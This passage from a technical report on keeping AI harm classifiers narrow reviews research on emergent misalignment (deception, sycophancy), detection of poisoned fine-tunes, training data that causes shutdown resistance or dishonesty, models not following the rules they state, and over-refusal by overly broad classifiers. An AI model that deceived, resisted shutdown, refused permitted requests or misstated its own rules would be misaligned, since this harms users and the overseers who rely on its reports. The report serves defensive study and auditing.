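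A fixed audit set can't show that users have started writing differently, so the operator still needs some live samples. Comparing these monthly at the 5% level gives roughly a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. A single bad month is therefore better treated as a reason to draw a second sample than as proof. The operator should also keep the audit set away from whoever trains the classifier, since a model trained on those messages will pass without being any narrower.

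When wrong flags rise after an update that changed both the model and the policy, the operator can test all four combinations of old and new model and policy. If flags rise only under the new policy, whichever model applies it, the broadening is ordered by the policy. If they rise with the new model even under the old policy, the broadening is learned by the model. This test works for models that take the policy as an input and respond to changes in it, and the policy-change benchmarks described earlier can check whether they do. For a classifier trained on labels, the operator would have to retrain the new model on labels made under the old policy.

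### Checking the host model for carry-over

Scope tests cover what a classifier flags. If the same language model also answers customers' questions, its developer needs to know whether the training changed those answers too.

EMERGE, the benchmark that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduced in November 2026, has 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and abusive language. Its developers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls barely changed. They measured each behaviour's rate $r$ before and after training and reported

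$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

which is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible. If a model's rate of deception goes from 60% to 80%, $\Delta$ is 0.5, because the rate has covered half the remaining distance to 100%.

The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship with model size, so a small guard model isn't necessarily safe from side effects. Qwen's result may be due to the training method, which left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points of general ability, which could account for part of its shift.

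EMERGE found changes that a single misalignment rate missed. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight best-known questions, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The rate on those questions still tracked the overall size of the change well, with a correlation of 0.84.

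The measurements depend on two language models as judges, whose scores one person checked, and on one training run for each combination. A more basic problem for harm classifiers is that EMERGE tests for bad behaviour, whereas a model that generalised too far from labelling threats would probably become too strict. For four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content, a refusal counts as a good answer, so a model that refuses too often would get a better score. EMERGE records refusals separately, which gives some warning, but this would miss a model that answers a question about divorce and adds a lecture on marriage vows. The benchmark accepts new behaviours, so a developer worried about this could add one for unrequested moral criticism.

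Testing a model's answers can also miss a change that doesn't show in them yet. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looked for such changes in the model's activations. The method runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to filter out features linked to writing style, and sums the squares of what remains to get a score. A developer compares this score with the score from a fine-tuning run known to be clean.

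Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into otherwise harmless training data. For a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, CANARY's score separated contaminated models from clean ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.000) when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. A method based on generated text detected nothing below 7.5%. CANARY did worse on a SmolLM2 model, with an AUC of about 0.82. Its AUC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh trained the Qwen model through a small adapter instead of updating all its weights, which is a practical weakness because fine-tuning with adapters is common. The separation hardly grew as the harmful share rose from 1% to 20%, which suggests that the score can detect contamination but not measure how much there is.

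CANARY gave no signal when the Qwen model was trained on a harmless legal persona. Parekh counts this as a strength because it means fewer false alarms. But a stern moral judge would be a persona too, and its training data would be correctly labelled threats, with no bad advice. CANARY might well miss this change in character. It also requires a trusted copy of the original model, and Parekh tested it only on models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

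The check that needs the least compute would be to read the training data and predict its side effects before training a model. In November 2026, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues showed how hard this is in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used automated searches to build 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples. Training a small model on any one of them changes its behaviour in one of eight ways that someone reading the data wouldn't expect. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

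Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read some of the datasets and picked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets cause several of the behaviours, and always answering that the model would resist being shut down would have been right 67% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%. When Ye and colleagues counted only the behaviour each dataset was built to cause, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

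These datasets are harder than ordinary ones because the search favoured surprising effects, and some of the effects vanished when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. None of the eight behaviours is moral strictness. Still, 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models they tried, so the effects seem to come largely from the data, and prediction may improve. Real training data can be just as misleading. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which came to light only after the model's release. A developer therefore has to test the trained model even if the threat labels look harmless.

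### Keeping a classifier narrow, and what it costs

The surest way to stop a classifier's judgment from spreading to the assistant is to keep the two separate, because training a separate guard model can't change the assistant's weights. However, a second model that reads every message needs extra memory and computing time. A probe avoids most of this and also leaves the assistant's weights unchanged. If one model must do both jobs, training only its last layers may reduce the spread.

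Separation does not reduce learned broadening. Hard negatives are the best-supported remedy for that, but they make the classifier miss some harm. In López-Ávila and colleagues' experiment, matched pairs cut refusals of harmless political requests by 29 percentage points and refusals of harmful ones by 4. If 1% of requests were harmful, the change would prevent about 2,870 refusals of harmless requests in every 10,000 requests and let through 4 more harmful ones. That is a good trade-off for political manipulation, but perhaps not for death threats. Boundary-paired training, which varies the rule instead of the message, somewhat reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of policy.

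A developer can also make the classifier name the rule behind each flag. Under the prompt in *GMP* (2026), a benchmark with changing rules, text is safe "unless it clearly violates a specific rule" on a list, and the prompt's examples give a reason with the verdict. In one example, the rules permit insults but forbid hatred based on nationality, and the text calls someone "a complete clown". A model that tends to flag any rudeness could flag this text only by misusing a rule or inventing one, which a reviewer could catch.

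However, the rule a model names may not be the reason for its answer. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models to state their own rules for 45 categories of harmful request, then tested whether they followed them. Depending on the model, behaviour matched the stated rule in about 25 to 80% of cases. Most failures came from models that claimed to refuse every request in a category and then helped. The most consistent model, o4-mini, couldn't give a testable rule for 29% of the categories. Mittal studied rules the models made up themselves, so a guard model with a written policy in its prompt may do better.

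A simple check is to delete the named rule and run the message again. If the flag remains and no other rule covers the message, the named rule wasn't the reason. Only flagged messages need the second run, so a classifier that flags 2% of messages needs about 2% more computation. Dropping the flags that fail this check will also let through some real threats, especially ones the policy's author didn't describe well.

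Abstention means that the classifier passes uncertain messages to a person instead of judging them. If 1% of a million daily messages are uncertain and each takes 30 seconds to read, staff will spend about 83 hours a day reading them. Until someone reads a message, a possible threat stays up or an innocent message stays hidden. Abstention also doesn't catch confident mistakes. For example, a classifier that has broadened may give the necklace confession a threat score of 0.95.

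Offering the model an extra label, "wrong but not covered", might help with those, as long as the label triggers no action. But it would also create a list of people who have confessed to something, which an operator might later find a use for. It would be safer to count these labels for the scope test and then delete them.

Two more elaborate designs are meant to show the grounds for each decision. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the policy passages most relevant to a text. One copy of a language model argues that the text is harmful, another defends it, and after two rounds a third acts as judge. The judge scores the text from 1 to 3 for breaking the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", and 4 means "borderline".

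Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the system's safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, without retraining, and it correctly classified 90 of 100 edits. The specialised gpt-oss-safeguard also got 90, and the general model it is based on got 86. With only 100 edits, a difference of four could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that the debate adds much. Two rounds of debate take five model calls per text instead of one, and weaker models sometimes produce output that the software can't read.

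CourtGuard can also judge a text on grounds outside its policy. The prosecuting model is allowed to cite "ethical principles" as well as the retrieved rules, and a text that breaks no rule but seems dangerous can score 1 for rule-breaking and 3 for practical danger, a total that counts as borderline. Removing the appeal to ethics and the score for practical danger would make the classifier narrower.

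SafetyAnalyst, a system by Li and colleagues, lists the possible harms and benefits of answering a chatbot request and uses 28 adjustable weights to set how much they count. Sixteen of the weights are for categories of harmful action, so an operator interested only in violence could set the other fifteen to zero. An auditor could easily see if someone later raised the weight for political content. But the weights don't control what the language model puts in each category, so an affair would still count if the model listed it as a risk of violence.

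The 2025 version of SafetyAnalyst had an average F1 score of 81% across six public benchmarks, compared with 72% for the guard model WildGuard and 82% for GPT-4. On a set of 100 clearly dangerous prompts, however, it missed about 20, judging by its score, while WildGuard missed one. SafetyAnalyst also takes 6.12 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.22 for WildGuard, so one graphics processor would need 71 days to check a million prompts instead of two and a half. Running its harm and benefit models in parallel would halve the time, but it would still be far too slow for a busy platform, though fast enough for reviewing appeals.

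### Rules for the people who use it

None of these designs can stop an operator from ordering a classifier to judge more broadly; only limits on the operator can prevent that. A policy-following system enforces whatever policy it is given, broad or narrow, and Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a poorly defined or overly broad policy could lead to automated over-censorship.

The first is a written purpose specific enough that someone could violate it. It might read, "This system finds serious threats of violence in public comments so that moderators can read them. Nobody may use its scores to rank users or to screen job applicants." A vague purpose is of little use. The purpose of ICE's Extreme Vetting Initiative, for example, was to predict who would contribute positively to society.

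Any new use should then need approval from someone who doesn't benefit from it. That person should ask for a new scope test and an estimate of the base rate in the new setting. In an emergency, people could die while waiting for approval, so an operator could allow urgent changes that lapse after 30 days unless the approver confirms them.

Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders spot a change, but it could also help people who write threats word them to score just below the thresholds. A reasonable compromise is to publish the date of each change and its effect on the number of flags, and to give auditors the exact values.

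People can appeal only decisions they know about. Someone whose comment is deleted can object, but nobody learns that the FBI's software gave their tip a low score or that a contractor counted their post as negative. For these hidden uses, outside audits must replace appeals. An auditor can run a scope test on invented messages without seeing private data. To find ordered broadening, the auditor would also need dated copies of the policy and thresholds, a list of everyone who receives the scores, and case files showing what happened after a flag.

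### What EU and US law requires

EU law requires several of these limits, depending on who runs the classifier. The Digital Services Act has covered online platforms generally since February 2024. Platforms must explain their moderation rules and tools, including automated ones, and tell users why they removed a post. All but the smallest must publish yearly indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. They must also let users complain, and they can't settle those complaints by automated means alone. The very largest platforms must have an independent audit every year. The Act lets a platform adopt a broader policy but makes it much harder to do so quietly.

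The AI Act is stricter about judging people. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. They include social scoring and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The last ban applies when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, so police may still use a classifier to find threatening messages. But police may not predict that someone will turn violent solely because software rated their character as bad.

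The Act also has a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing the security risk that a traveller poses and would probably cover a European version of Extreme Vetting. These systems must have human oversight, but the deadline for most uses on the list is now 2 December 2027. The oversight duties themselves haven't changed (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 in June to postpone some of the obligations (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council then gave its final approval (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

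One provision of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring approval for new uses. An organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of its provider, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. A border agency that bought a comment filter and used it to screen visa applicants would have to do the testing and paperwork for a border-screening system. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, calls this year's changes more cosmetic than real and says they only bought time. For a traveller scored by such a system next spring, the delay means another year without the Act's guarantee of human oversight.

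In the United States, the main federal rules cover the government's own systems. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Officials can grant waivers, and the FBI's record suggests that agencies don't always comply by the deadline. An agency's own rating of a system can also determine whether the requirements apply. ICE's tip-sorting tool is exempt because its department rated it as not high-impact.

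Private companies have much more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms that remove, in good faith, material they consider violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". That last phrase is about as broad as Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts", so a platform that widened its policy from threats to anything immoral would still be protected. There is a good argument for this freedom, because without it the government would decide what private websites have to publish. But this freedom also leaves purpose limits and appeals mostly to the companies.

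The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and M-25-21 excludes national security systems. An intelligence agency that sorts intercepted messages is therefore among the operators with the fewest outside checks, and the people it scores are among the least likely to find out.

### When reviewers defer to the score

Nearly all of these rules include human review, but it may be a formality. A tired reviewer who sees "threat: 0.93" beside a message has a reason to agree, especially if dismissing a real threat would end their career and nobody would notice if they upheld a false one.

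In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, about a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rules on automated decisions can therefore still apply when a person nominally makes the final choice. The EU's AI Act similarly expects people overseeing a system to know about the tendency to over-rely on its output. Operators can do better by measuring that tendency, since knowing about it won't cure it.

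Operators can measure how much reviewers defer to the classifier by adding messages that the policy clearly doesn't cover to the review queue, as if the classifier had flagged them, and counting how many the reviewers uphold. Of the 200 flags in the first table of this report, 80 were real threats and 120 were not. If reviewers uphold 95% of the real threats and 30% of the planted messages, and treat the false flags like the planted messages, they will pass on about 76 real threats and 36 false ones. That raises precision from 40% to 68%, so even fairly deferential reviewers do some good. If they uphold nearly every planted message, review will probably remove very few false flags.

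The planted messages should include confessions of fraud and infidelity, because reviewers may disapprove of them just as the classifier does. The reviewers' agreement would then seem to confirm that the classifier was right, even though neither had followed the policy.

Reviewers are likely to defer less to the classifier if they record a decision before seeing its score, quote both the rule and the words that break it, and read the original message rather than another model's summary. If these steps add a minute per flag, 1,200 flags a week would take another 20 hours, which a school district could manage more easily than a platform with a million flags. A platform that can't spare the time should keep the automated response mild and easy to reverse, such as hiding a comment until someone can read it.
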